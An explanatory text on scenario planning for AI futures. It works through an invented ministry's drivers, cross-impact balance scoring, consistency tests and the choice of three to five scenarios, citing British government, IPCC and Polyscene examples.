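| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI is everywhere in business and daily life and has much autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
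| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Countries still compete but agree on standards |

The 2023 set had only five drivers. One of them, "level and distribution of use", covered both how much people used AI and what this did to their jobs. "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a scenario about automation, scored 3 on it. So did "AI 'Wild West'", a scenario about a flood of moderately capable systems and malicious tools. A reader couldn't tell from a 3 whether many firms had adopted AI or many people had lost their jobs.

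In 2026, after comments from peer reviewers, the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement and adoption into two scores. The scores are close in most scenarios. Slow Burn has 1 for both, Open Frontier has 3 for both, and Transformation Economy has 5 for adoption and 4 for displacement. Augmented Growth is the exception, with 4 for adoption and 2 for displacement. That scenario alone justifies the split, because a government that resisted AI to protect jobs would be making a mistake there, and a single score would have hidden this.

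Each extra driver makes the set harder to handle, because adding one with two states doubles the number of combinations. CFG's nine yes/no drivers give 512. With too few drivers, though, futures that require different decisions look the same. The ministry settles on four drivers. Capability growth has three states and the others have two each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, few enough for a small team to read through in an afternoon.

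### Extreme states, moderate states and thresholds

The ends of the British scales are relative to the present and to what could happen by 2030. A 1 on capability still means far more capable AI than in 2026, a 1 on adoption still means widespread use, and a 5 on security still leaves some malicious use. This keeps the scales within the range that the office considers plausible, but someone who sees "Capability: 1" on a chart will probably imagine weak AI. Scores from the 2023 and 2026 sets are also hard to compare, because each set has a different baseline year.

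The office describes only the two ends of the scale, so the scores from 2 to 4 are undefined. In the office's own document, the text of Slow Burn gives distribution and model access a 3, but an annex says the office changed this score from 1 to 2. Without definitions of a 2 and a 3, an outsider can't tell which score is right.

For the 2023 set, the office gave each driver two plausible but extreme outcomes. Extreme outcomes keep the scenarios far apart and force users to think about futures they would rather ignore. But the real outcome will often fall between the two, and then nobody can say which one came true. Moderate outcomes can make the scenarios so similar that one plan suits them all and the exercise tests nothing.

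The ministry instead divides the whole range of outcomes at fixed thresholds, so that every outcome belongs to exactly one state. An extreme future and a moderate one can share a state, and the writers must decide later which to describe. Outcomes just above and just below a threshold fall into different states even though they are almost the same. The ministry accepts this because it wants to be able to check the result.

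### The running example: four drivers and nine states

| State | What must be true at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| A1: capability growth slows | AI does at least as well as an ordinary professional in fewer than half of the test projects |
| A2: capability growth continues | AI does at least as well as an ordinary professional in half or more of the projects, but beats a top expert in fewer than 90% |
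| A3: capability growth accelerates | AI beats a top expert in at least 90% of the projects |
| B1: investment in computing contracts | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together report less capital spending for 2030 than for 2026, after inflation |
| B2: investment in computing expands | They report at least as much |
| C1: limits on frontier training are light | No American law meets the definition of C2 |
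| C2: limits on frontier training are binding | An American law in force forbids companies to train models above a stated amount of computing power without the government's permission |
| D1: workplace adoption is narrow | In the national labour survey, fewer than half of the country's employees say they use AI on most working days |
| D2: workplace adoption is broad | At least half say so |

The test for driver A is invented. An institute independent of the AI companies collects 100 unpublished projects from twenty computer-based occupations. Each project takes a professional about three months, and an ordinary professional and a top expert have both completed it. Judges compare their results with the AI system's without knowing who produced which. The three states roughly match the British office's three paths for capability.

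The three-month figure comes from a check against the trend. The Government Office for Science cites a finding by METR, a research group that measures AI systems, that in February 2026 the best systems could complete software tasks that take people 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. It also cites 2025 estimates that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 58 months from February 2026 to December 2030 allow just over eight doublings, which would bring the length to about 3,700 hours, or two years of full-time work. AI systems that still failed at most three-month projects would therefore be well behind the trend, so "slows" is an accurate description of A1.

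The ministry doesn't define A3 by the length of a task because, by the same calculation, if the length doubled every four months, systems would reach tasks of nearly 150 years by the end of 2030, and nobody could test that. Comparing systems with top experts would still work. The test covers twenty occupations because the trend comes from software, where a computer can often check the answer, and progress in other office work may be slower.

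The other three drivers need less work. For B, the appliedAI Institute puts the 2026 investment of the four largest American data-centre operators at more than $600 billion, and their annual reports will show later spending. If spending doubled by 2028 and then fell by a third, investors would call it a crash, but the state would still be B2 because spending would be higher than in 2026. The ministry could choose another rule, as long as it does so before the event.

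Driver C refers to American law because this invented country buys nearly all its AI from American companies. Voluntary promises by those companies don't count. Driver D counts employees rather than firms because a firm with 2,000 staff can report that it uses AI when only a few of them do. According to the Government Office for Science, about one firm in four in Britain used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. Unlike the British adoption score, D doesn't measure how much AI is allowed to do on its own at work.

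### Common failures and how to spot them

Two drivers may really be one if nobody can tell a believable story in which they move in different directions. The appliedAI Institute uses four drivers: new AI designs and training methods, the autonomy of AI agents, the automation of AI research and software engineering, and robotics. It describes each under the same three projections, "Plateau", "Continued Pace" and "Accelerated". That suits its purpose of estimating how fast AI will advance. In a scenario set, though, four drivers that always moved together would produce only three futures, instead of the 81 possible if each could vary separately.

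The ministry can keep both A and B as drivers, because AI progress and spending on computing power could move in different directions. Better algorithms could sustain progress while spending fell, and companies could spend heavily for little gain. The two drivers are still linked, since companies buy computing power to build better AI, and some combinations of them may fail the consistency test.

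Another common mistake is to define states with adjectives. In the appliedAI Institute's summary, capability gains are "marginal", "steady" or "compounding", and two careful readers could classify the same year differently. One simple way to test the definitions is to ask two people who didn't write them to classify the present. If they disagree, the definitions need numbers or named events.

A yes/no question also needs an answer that someone can check. CFG would count a public backlash as real if more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanted to shut down AI progress completely, which a pollster could check. Its driver "scalable alignment" is much harder to check. The answer is yes if a known method robustly ensures that AI systems share their developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. CFG doesn't say how an outsider would tell whether such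 a method exists.

A missing driver is harder to notice, because the set looks complete without it. One sign is that writers can produce two very different stories from the same combination, and the user would make a different decision in each. The ministry's example has this problem. Suppose that AI capability continues to grow, investment expands, limits are light and adoption is broad. Firms could use AI mainly to help their clerks or mainly to replace them, and the four drivers don't determine which. The second ten centres might be unnecessary in one case and far too few in the other. A fifth driver with two states would distinguish these cases but raise the number of combinations from 24 to 48. The ministry leaves it out to keep the example small, so writers must state which case they assume in every scenario with broad adoption.

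The Government Office for Science also names two possible gaps in its own set of drivers, neither of which has its own score. It says that public trust could prove to be one of the most important influences on adoption, and that shortages of computing power, data and energy might limit the use of AI in many futures.

The last way a driver can fail is that events move outside its range within a year. CFG considered and dropped a driver called "quick AI uptake", defined as more than one billion people using AI systems every week. ChatGPT alone had roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024, when CFG was about to start, and about 800 million by October 2025, six months after CFG finished. If CFG had kept this driver, its "no" state would soon have been useless for planning.

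A team can catch the problem early by calculating when the trend would cross each threshold. In the ministry's case, if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it would reach three months of work in early 2029. If it doubles every four months, it would get there before the end of 2027, and A1 could become impossible for software jobs within months of the first contract. The ministry should therefore run the test every year and redefine driver A if AI passes the halfway mark early.

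## Testing which combinations are consistent

The ministry can't write a story for each of its 24 combinations, and some are internally inconsistent because their states undermine one another. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, calls consistency a safeguard against arbitrary scenarios. Analysts can't compare a scenario for 2030 with the facts until 2030, so they compare its parts with each other. A combination that passes this check may still be implausible for other reasons.

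Some tests take an afternoon at a whiteboard and others need software. They don't all leave the same futures standing.

### The two-by-two grid

The quickest procedure is the two-by-two grid that the World Economic Forum used, with one scenario for each quadrant. The ministry would probably cross capability growth with workplace adoption, because both scored 5 for importance. The grid allows only two states per driver, so the ministry would have to drop the middle state of capability growth (A2).

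| | Narrow adoption (D1) | Broad adoption (D2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability growth slows (A1)** | Slow progress, few daily users | Slow progress, many daily users |
| **Capability growth accelerates (A3)** | Expert-level AI, few daily users | Expert-level AI, many daily users |

Managers can remember four scenarios, and an empty quadrant makes them think about a future they would have skipped, such as expert-level AI that few people use. But the grid doesn't test whether a combination is consistent, and its users assume that all four quadrants are possible. Investment and limits on training, the two drivers that are not on the axes, can combine in four ways within each quadrant, and the writer picks one by intuition. The grid also leaves out the eight combinations that contain A2.

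An analyst can check an existing scenario grid for consistency. In *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2023) does this for an invented city whose transport scenarios had been placed on two axes by intuition. He lists the drivers behind the stories, scores how they affect one another, and finds a problem with the consistency of one scenario, "The Unfinished". He then corrects and expands the diagram.

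This task is hard to do by intuition because the number of influences grows much faster than the number of drivers. Weimer-Jehle notes that ten drivers can affect one another in 90 ways, about half of which usually matter, so a writer would have to keep some 45 influences in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit of what people can handle at about seven elements, and later research suggests the limit is lower. Even the ministry's four drivers can affect one another in twelve ways.

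### Morphological analysis and the British case

In morphological analysis, analysts list every combination of states and then check whether the two states in each pair could be true at once. If they could not, the analysts rule out every combination that contains that pair.

The ministry has 30 such pairs. Suppose its officials can't imagine AI that beats top experts (A3) in a world where investment has contracted (B1). Ruling out that pair removes four combinations, one for each way of filling in the other two drivers, and leaves 20. The officials could have read through all 24 combinations just as quickly, but checking pairs saves time when there are more drivers. Ten drivers with three states each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and ruling out one pair removes 6,561 combinations.

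The Government Office for Science combined this procedure with workshops and impact mapping to build its 2023 AI scenarios. More than 70 experts took part. Five drivers with two outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The office tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

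The British analysts therefore cut nineteen combinations because they failed the consistency test, and another eight that passed it but lost the vote. If a minister asks why a certain future is missing from the set, it could be for either reason, but only a failed test suggests that the future can't happen.

Striking out pairs is a blunt test because it treats every pair as either possible or impossible. The ministry, for example, struck out a pair too hastily. It had kept A and B as separate drivers because progress doesn't depend on spending alone, so a contraction in spending makes it harder for progress to accelerate but doesn't rule it out. Under this test, the officials can only ignore the tension or treat it as a contradiction. They also can't add up small tensions. If three drivers each make a state slightly less likely, no pair is struck out, so the combination survives.

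The test also ignores the direction of influence. Kosow explains that analysts use this kind of analysis to judge whether two developments can coexist, whereas they use cross-impact balance to judge which one influences the other. For example, accelerating capability (A3) may frighten Congress into passing binding limits on training (C2), which would then slow progress. A single judgment of whether A3 and C2 are compatible can't record both effects.

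### How cross-impact balance works

A cross-impact balance, or CIB, scores how each state favours or hinders every other and keeps the combinations that support themselves. It descends from cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Hayward introduced in 1968 to compute probable developments from experts' judgements about how events affect one another. Critics objected that such judgements were too soft for complicated calculations. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the balance version in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets and published it in 2006. It needs only addition and comparison:

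1. Take one state and ask how it would directly affect each state of every other driver. Score the effect from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours), with 0 for no effect. Repeat this for every state.
2. Take one combination. For each driver, add up the scores that the chosen states of the other drivers give to each of its states.
3. Check whether the chosen state has the highest total for its driver. A tie for first place is good enough.
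4. Keep the combination if every driver passes this check. Then go on to the next combination.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, writes the rule as an inequality. Let zᵢ be the state that the combination contains for driver i, and let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the effect of state k of driver i on state l of driver j. The combination is consistent if, for every driver j and every state l of that driver,

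Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l).

The left side is the total for the chosen state, and the right side is the total for any state that could replace it.

His small example is a group of five people with opinions on some public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations. Helen's opinion strongly influences Tom's, and Ray tends to take the opposite view to Max. Only two combinations pass the consistency test. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement and the rest disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. They are linked through other members of the group, so a comparison of pairs would miss the connection.

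The standard demonstration in Weimer-Jehle's book is an invented country called Somewhereland. It has six drivers, including government, foreign policy and social cohesion, whose states form 486 combinations, and ten of these are consistent. Free software called ScenarioWizard does the arithmetic, so real studies can be much larger. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of ten global systems with three to five states each, giving at least 59,000 combinations. Researchers at ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* in Stuttgart, where the method is based, have also used it to study Lima's water supply and obesity in young people.

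### Scoring the ministry's drivers

The ministry's scores are invented, like the rest of its example. Each row shows how one driver's state affects the states of the other drivers.

| If this state holds | Effect on A1, A2, A3 (capability growth) | Effect on B1, B2 (investment) | Effect on C1, C2 (limits on training) | Effect on D1, D2 (adoption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: growth slows | | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
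| A2: growth continues | | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A3: growth accelerates | | −2, 2 | −2, 2 | −2, 2 |
| B1: investment contracts | 2, 0, −2 | | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| B2: investment expands | −2, 1, 1 | | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| C1: limits are light | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | | −1, 1 |
| C2: limits are binding | 1, 1, −2 | 1, −1 | | 1, −1 |
| D1: adoption is narrow | 1, 0, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −1 | |
| D2: adoption is broad | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 2 | −1, 1 | |

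Each score needs a reason. The officials give A3 a +2 on binding limits because they expect Congress to become alarmed if AI begins to beat top experts. Binding limits get a −2 on A3 because companies could no longer freely train the largest models, but the limits would not hinder steady growth. Broad adoption gets a +2 on expanding investment because paying customers attract capital. Expanding investment gets a +1 on light limits because companies with more at stake lobby harder.

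The scores for one driver in each row add up to zero, so positive scores for some of its states are offset by negative scores for others. Weimer-Jehle recommends this but doesn't require it. He proves that adding the same number to all of a row's scores for one driver doesn't change which scenarios are consistent, because every total for that driver rises equally. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number doesn't change them either, so an official whose scores are all double a colleague's will get the same scenarios.

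### Two combinations out of 24

Take the combination the ministry calls Stall, in which capability growth slows, investment contracts, limits are light and adoption is narrow (A1 B1 C1 D1). For capability growth, the officials add the effects of the other three states:

- contracting investment: 2, 0, −2
- light limits: −1, 0, 1
- narrow adoption: 1, 0, −1.

The totals are 2 for A1, 0 for A2 and −2 for A3. A1 has the highest total and is the state in Stall, so capability growth passes. The officials repeat the sum for the other three drivers. The next table has the results for Stall and three other combinations, with the chosen state's total in bold.

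| Combination | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2 | C1, C2 | D1, D2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall (A1 B1 C1 D1) | **2**, 0, −2 | **4**, −4 | **3**, −3 | **2**, −2 | Passes |
| Regulated growth (A2 B2 C2 D2) | −2, **2**, 0 | −2, **2** | 0, **0** | −1, **1** | Passes with a tie on C |
| Unregulated acceleration (A3 B2 C1 D2) | −4, 1, **3** | −4, **4** | **−2**, 2 | −4, **4** | Fails on C |
| Present course (A2 B2 C1 D2) | −4, **1**, 3 | −3, **3** | **0**, 0 | −3, **3** | Fails on A |

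Of the 24 combinations, only Stall and Regulated growth pass. Stall passes comfortably because slow progress discourages investors and customers, the lack of money and customers keeps progress slow, and Congress sees little to regulate.

Regulated growth passes only because the test accepts ties. Expanding investment favours light limits by as much as broad adoption favours binding ones, so the scores favour neither. Weimer-Jehle calls such a combination marginally consistent. It contains nothing that would remove the binding limits but also nothing that explains them, so whoever writes the scenario will have to supply a cause.

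### One judgement adds a scenario

Unregulated acceleration fails the consistency test only on driver C, which depends on whether a law is in force at the end of 2030. In this scenario, AI beats top experts and investment and adoption are high, and the officials' scores imply that Congress would respond with binding limits. But if AI progress accelerates in 2029, lawmakers may still be holding hearings when the period ends.

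If governments don't react to the acceleration in time, the effect of A3 on the two states of C changes from −2 and 2 to 0 and 0, and the other scores stay the same. In Unregulated acceleration, the totals for light and binding limits are now both 0, so the combination passes with a tie. Stall and Regulated growth don't contain A3, so they pass as before. No other combination passes, so the ministry now has three consistent combinations instead of two.

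The officials changed two of the 60 scores, both based on one judgement about the speed of legislation. The change added the future in which clerks would face the most capable AI, which a ministry planning training centres would hardly want to leave out. The ministry uses the amended scores from here on.

With these scores, only two quadrants of the earlier grid contain a consistent combination: slow progress with few users (Stall) and expert-level AI with many users (Unregulated acceleration). A team that relied on the grid would have written two stories that the scores don't support and had no place for Regulated growth. The grid's defenders could reply that an unlikely quadrant is useful for provoking thought. That is fair as long as readers know which quadrants are included for that purpose.

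### A passing stage fails the test

In the Present course scenario, capability growth continues, investment expands, limits stay light and adoption is broad (A2 B2 C1 D2). Many people would expect something close to this if nothing special happened. The scenario fails the consistency test because A2 gets 1 point and A3 gets 3. The scores imply that with plenty of money, many users and few restrictions, progress would speed up rather than just continue.

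But the ministry wants to know what the world could look like on a particular date. Even if the officials are right that these conditions lead to acceleration, it may not have happened by the end of 2030. The test keeps combinations in which nothing is driving a change, but the world may well be changing when the ministry has to decide.

A procedure called succession shows what such a combination would change into. The analyst replaces each state that fails with the one that has the highest total, recalculates and repeats. For Present course, the first step replaces A2 with A3, which produces Unregulated acceleration. That combination is consistent under the amended scores, so the succession ends there.

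With the original scores, the succession continues. Acceleration leads to binding limits, the limits reduce capability growth from A3 to A2, and the succession ends at Regulated growth. So the ministry's one uncertain judgement also determines where the present course leads. If lawmakers react in time, it leads to regulation, and otherwise to a lightly regulated AI industry whose systems outperform experts.

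These steps have no dates, so they are not a timeline. The change from A2 to A3 might take six months or six years. Weimer-Jehle proves that every succession ends at either a consistent combination or a cycle, in which the same few combinations repeat forever. Some tables have no consistent combination.

Researchers have tried to add time to the method. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) is one attempt, and ZIRIUS lists a project on multi-stage scenarios, including disruptions and changes of path. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the human experts with simulated ones and adds uncertainty and sudden shocks to the succession. These extensions need more judgements than the basic method, such as how likely a shock is.

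A simpler remedy is to tolerate small failures. Kosow reports an argument from research on how societies change that inconsistencies are signs of movement, so slightly inconsistent scenarios deserve attention. In the ministry's case, a tolerance of one point would change nothing, but a tolerance of two would admit Present course and two more combinations. In one, progress continues although investment, adoption and regulation are all low (A2 B1 C1 D1). In the other, progress accelerates despite binding limits (A3 B2 C2 D2).

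The size of a failure helps distinguish a temporary stage from an incoherent combination. Present course fails by two points on one driver. If the officials instead combine expert-level AI with contracting investment, binding limits and few users (A3 B1 C2 D1), A3 scores nine points below A1. But someone has to choose how large a failure to tolerate, and a generous tolerance would readmit most of the combinations the test was meant to exclude.

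### What the test found in the IPCC's climate scenarios

Researchers have applied the method to one of the best-known sets of scenarios, the forty scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, published the report in 2000. The scenarios belong to four storylines called A1, A2, B1 and B2, which are unrelated to the ministry's states of the same names. The A2 storyline describes a divided world whose population keeps growing and whose technology advances slowly and unevenly. A1 has three versions, in which the world gets its energy mainly from fossil fuels, mainly from other sources, or from a balance of both.

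Scenario writers usually rely on their own sense of what fits together. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) reconstructed the assumptions in the IPCC's four storylines about how factors affect one another and ran a cross-impact balance on them. They found that the storylines differed widely in internal consistency. They also found several fully consistent combinations missing from the IPCC's set, which underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development.

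The missing combinations are the more important result, because readers may notice a somewhat inconsistent storyline, which its authors can then repair, but they won't notice one that was never written. The IPCC had considered high-carbon worlds, as the fossil-fuel version of A1 shows, but a planner testing a flood defence against the whole set would have seen too few of them.

A count of consistent combinations doesn't measure probability, because it depends on how finely the analysts divided the drivers, so the study doesn't show that high-carbon futures were more likely than the IPCC thought. The findings also rest on a reconstruction made a dozen years later, and the original authors might have scored some of the influences differently. Still, a systematic search found futures that a large group of specialists had left out, even though they had good reason to be thorough.

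### Coherent beliefs and true ones

The ministry's three combinations are consistent with what its officials believe about AI, companies and Congress. If those beliefs are wrong, the combinations can be consistent and still describe worlds that could never exist. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) describes consistent scenarios as "fixed points of a particular panel's collective judgement" and says that nobody has estimated them from data. Weimer-Jehle, who invented the method, makes a similar point in his book, where one section is titled "CIB Does Not Study Reality but Mental Models of Reality".

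One of Weimer-Jehle's own theorems strengthens the objection. He proves that for any set of scenarios, at least one table of scores produces exactly that set, although it may need extra drivers. He presents this as an advantage, since it means the method can represent any system with a finite number of states. It also means that a team could adjust its scores until its favourite scenarios passed, and readers couldn't tell from the finished table that it had done so.

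Defenders of the method usually argue that it makes beliefs open to inspection. Kosow describes how hard this is with written storylines and computer models. The assumptions behind a storyline often stay in the writers' heads. Computer models look more scientific, but they can contain hundreds of assumptions that outsiders, and sometimes even the modellers, can't find. People who had no part in building a set of scenarios need a record of the reasoning to decide whether to use them, and a table of scores can provide one.

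Suppose an outsider reads the ministry's table and questions the first row, where slowing progress favours narrow adoption by 2 points. In one ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, cheap AI tools spread even though progress disappoints. If the outsider replaces 2, −2 with 0, 0, a fourth combination passes, which joins Stall's other three states with broad adoption (A1 B1 C1 D2). The ministry and its critic can then argue about whether clerks would take up AI that has stopped improving, and could look for evidence in how offices adopted earlier software after it had matured. Without the table, the critic could only have said that the scenarios felt too gloomy about adoption.

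The ministry keeps its own score because it doubts that half of all employees would use such AI on most working days. But the exchange works only if the officials have written down their reasons, because a critic who sees only a "2" can tell that they expected an effect but has to guess why.

Weimer-Jehle repeats a more ambitious argument for the method, Vanessa Schweizer's comparison with a long debate in psychology that Paul Meehl began in 1954. Meehl asked whether experts in a case conference or a fixed formula would better predict outcomes such as whether an offender would reoffend. The evidence favoured the formula. By analogy, a calculation should combine judgements about the future better than a workshop does.

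The analogy supports using a calculation to add up the scores more than it supports the scores themselves. A calculation includes every influence in the table and treats the ten-thousandth combination the same way as the first. But psychologists could check both methods against the number of offenders who reoffended, whereas scenario analysts have no such count for their tables. The scores in a cross-impact balance also still come from experts, who may share the same blind spot.

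Experts who disagree are therefore useful. Weimer-Jehle describes several ways to handle conflicting scores, such as adding the experts' tables together or calculating the scenarios for each expert separately. Adding is quicker, but it can hide a dispute. If half the officials expect Congress to react in time and half don't, the sum gives a moderate reaction that nobody predicted. Separate calculations would show that the two groups agree on Stall and Regulated growth and disagree only about Unregulated acceleration. The ministry should also finalise its table before anyone runs the calculation, to guard against adjusting scores to fit a favoured scenario. It should record every later change with its reason, as it did with the effect of A3 on C.

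## Choosing three to five scenarios

Three of the ministry's combinations passed the consistency test, and a fourth, Present course, narrowly failed. Most teams have more combinations to choose from. The British government's analysts, for example, had thirteen left for their 2023 set and published five.

### Where the figure comes from

The usual number of scenarios is three to five. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) says that workshops produce this many, citing a 2013 review of scenario planning by Amer, Daim and Jetter. This describes what practitioners do, but it isn't evidence that people who read four scenarios make better decisions than people who read two or eight.

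Other advice also rests on custom. Mind Tools' *Scenario Planning*, an infographic from a training company, recommends four or five scenarios. Business901, a business blog, quotes a book reporting that Shell tried two, three and four and found that four encouraged divergent thinking. This is secondhand evidence from one company, and Wack's team gave Shell's managers six scenarios in 1972. The sets of AI scenarios from the British government, the OECD, CFG, Policy Horizons Canada and the World Economic Forum all contain four or five, but this may only mean that their makers learned the same habit.

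One practical argument for a small number of scenarios is that they are easier to remember. A minister who hears a new proposal in a meeting should be able to compare it with every scenario without opening the report. Miller's limit of about seven elements supports writing few scenarios, but it doesn't establish five as the maximum, because it came from experiments with simple items such as digits and tones, and a scenario is a long story.

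The amount of work, the other argument for the limit, doesn't explain it either. When Wack's French team planned for four scenarios in full, the work almost quadrupled. Each scenario therefore takes a lot of work, but the fifth takes no more than the fourth. Three to five is a reasonable habit, but a team with a good reason to write a sixth should do so.

No readable set of scenarios can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so the few in it have to differ in ways that matter to the decision. Some critics think three is absurdly few. Before a business war game, the consultant Mark Chussil asked each team of executives to list the actions it could take. The lists had between 8 and 17 entries, which made 39,382,200 possible combinations. Chussil calculates in *The How-Likely Case* that a best, a worst and a most likely scenario would cover 0.000007618% of them. His arithmetic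 is right, but even 500 scenarios would cover only about 0.0013%.

### The trouble with three

With three scenarios, readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast and the outer two as its margin of error. Common practice encourages this. *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an OTexts forecasting textbook, says it is usual to present a "best", a "middle" and a "worst" case. One of the outlines in Business901 is "Worst Case, Most Likely, Best Case", which labels the middle scenario as the forecast.

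The café owner's set has this problem. Busy Street, As Now and Quiet Street run from good to bad, and a hurried reader would plan for As Now, even though the owner labelled Busy Street "most plausible".

Adding a fourth scenario removes the single middle one, but the scenarios can still form a ladder, differing only in how much of one thing happens. The OECD's four scenarios, which run from Progress Stalls to Progress Accelerates, are an example. A ladder is a poor test of a plan because the obvious response is to do a little more or a little less. To avoid this, a team needs scenarios that are good for the user in one respect and bad in another. In the ministry's Stall scenario, for example, slow progress and falling investment hurt the economy, but few clerks need retraining.

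### Rules for the selection

Four rules cover most cases:

- Keep the combinations that differ most from one another.
- Keep one that is close to what the users expect.
- Keep the one that would do most damage to the plan.
- Record what you dropped and why.

To apply the rule about difference, the ministry counts the drivers on which two combinations have different states.

| | Regulated growth (A2 B2 C2 D2) | Unregulated acceleration (A3 B2 C1 D2) | Present course (A2 B2 C1 D2) |
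|---|---|---|---|
| Stall (A1 B1 C1 D1) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Regulated growth | | 2 | 1 |
| Unregulated acceleration | | | 1 |

The three consistent combinations differ from each other on at least two drivers. Present course differs from two of them on only one driver, so it adds little variety. It adds the least of the three combinations that the ministry would admit by tolerating a failure of two points. Its differences from the consistent combinations total five, compared with six for acceleration despite binding limits (A3 B2 C2 D2) and seven for continued progress with little investment, regulation or adoption (A2 B1 C1 D1).

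The ministry keeps Present course anyway because it is what many readers expect. Wack included a surprise-free scenario for the same reason. Present course also differs from Regulated growth in what would follow 2030. Both end that year with the same level of AI in the same offices, but the ministry's scores imply that progress would speed up after Present course and stay steady under Regulated growth's limits. Demand for retraining in the 2030s could therefore be very different.

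The most damaging scenario depends on the plan the ministry chooses. If it signs for twenty centres, Stall would leave many of them empty. If it builds ten, Unregulated acceleration could leave it with too few, or with courses for jobs that AI already does. The ministry needs both scenarios to compare the plans, so it keeps all four.

The count is crude because it weights every driver equally and treats a jump from slowing to accelerating progress as no bigger than one from slowing to steady progress. But an outsider can repeat it, which is an advantage over the vote the British experts used.

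The ministry's record of dropped combinations starts like this:

| Dropped combination | Reason |
|---|---|
| Progress continues with little investment, regulation or adoption (A2 B1 C1 D1) | Few clerks would need retraining, so the decision would be the same as in Stall |
| Progress accelerates despite binding limits (A3 B2 C2 D2) | Clerks would face much the same AI as in Unregulated acceleration |
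| Expert-level AI that few people use, with high investment and light limits (A3 B2 C1 D1) | It fails the consistency test by eight points on adoption |

The ministry dropped the first two scenarios to save its readers' time, and the third because it doesn't think that scenario will happen. If trade unions later kept AI out of most offices, an official could look up the third entry and see which judgement was wrong.

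### A program that searches for outcomes

Polyscene, a program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, replaces this selection with a search. The analyst describes the subject by listing facts that can change, events that change them, and the conditions each event requires. The analyst also enters what each actor wants, what the organisation worries about, which drivers separate one future from another, and how the organisation expects those drivers to turn out. Finally, the analyst sets a limit on the number of events in a story. Polyscene then finds every combination of driver states that an acceptable story can reach within that limit, and returns one story for each.

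Abdelwahed and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972. Their model has five events:

- war breaks out in the Middle East
- an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, which requires a war
- the oil cartel imposes an embargo, which requires the resupply and a united cartel
- the cartel splits
- the importer's economy grows, which requires the split.

The drivers are whether the cartel stays united and whether the region is at war, so there are four possible outcomes. With at most three events, the model allows 14 sequences, including one in which nothing happens. Polyscene rejects ten because they contain a war or a split that leads to no later action. It rejects two more because they end with no net change in the importer's ability to buy oil, which is Shell's concern in the example. In one of the two remaining sequences, war leads to the resupply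 and then to the embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

With a budget of four events, a third outcome becomes possible, in which the cartel is divided and the region is at war. The war could come before or after the split, but Polyscene returns only one of these stories because both end with the same driver states. This keeps the set short, but it can hide an important cause, such as the reason for the café owner's low takings.

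The model and the budget determine the number of scenarios, so the analyst doesn't choose it directly. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' case study of possible wars between six countries, Polyscene found 5 outcomes with a budget of four events, 8 with five, 9 with six and 11 with seven. In a case study of the Suez Canal, it found 3 at each of these budgets. Eleven scenarios are too many for most boards, so someone would still have to select from them.

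Polyscene's budget favours futures a few events away from the present. Abdelwahed and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that familiar futures get no advantage, since Polyscene doesn't rank stories by likelihood. In the Suez model, a manufacturer stops a production line only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, so no story of five events includes a stoppage. Polyscene also can't return an event that the analyst left out. The Panama Canal model has no railway, so no scenario sends the cargo across Panama by train.

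One of Polyscene's rules conflicts with the ministry's. The program counts a scenario as challenging only if it ends differently from what the organisation expects, so it excludes the expected outcome. If the ministry entered Present course as its expectation, the program would never return that scenario. An analyst can switch the rule off, and should if the readers need to see their own view among the scenarios.

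### Language models as scenario writers

Language models have so far changed how scenarios are drafted more than how they are chosen. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a streamlined process that two companies used. It starts from the "ghost scenario", the often unspoken picture of the future that a company's present strategy depends on. Planners identify who will use the scenarios, list the assumptions in the ghost scenario and choose three to five of them to challenge. They then research alternatives, develop the scenarios and make sure that managers use them. Language models help with the research and writing. Since "three to five" here refers to assumptions, it is not evidence for the usual number of scenarios.

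Planners at Fazer, a Finnish food company, found 15 assumptions and held a two-day workshop with 20 senior staff. Within two months of starting, they had about six futures, and later dropped a few that were not distinct or relevant enough. Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, concentrated on two assumptions, one about AI's effect on jobs and one about government intervention. Its planners merged storylines with similar outcomes and kept four scenarios, the ghost scenario and three alternatives. A language model then wrote a story of life in Britain in 2040 for each.

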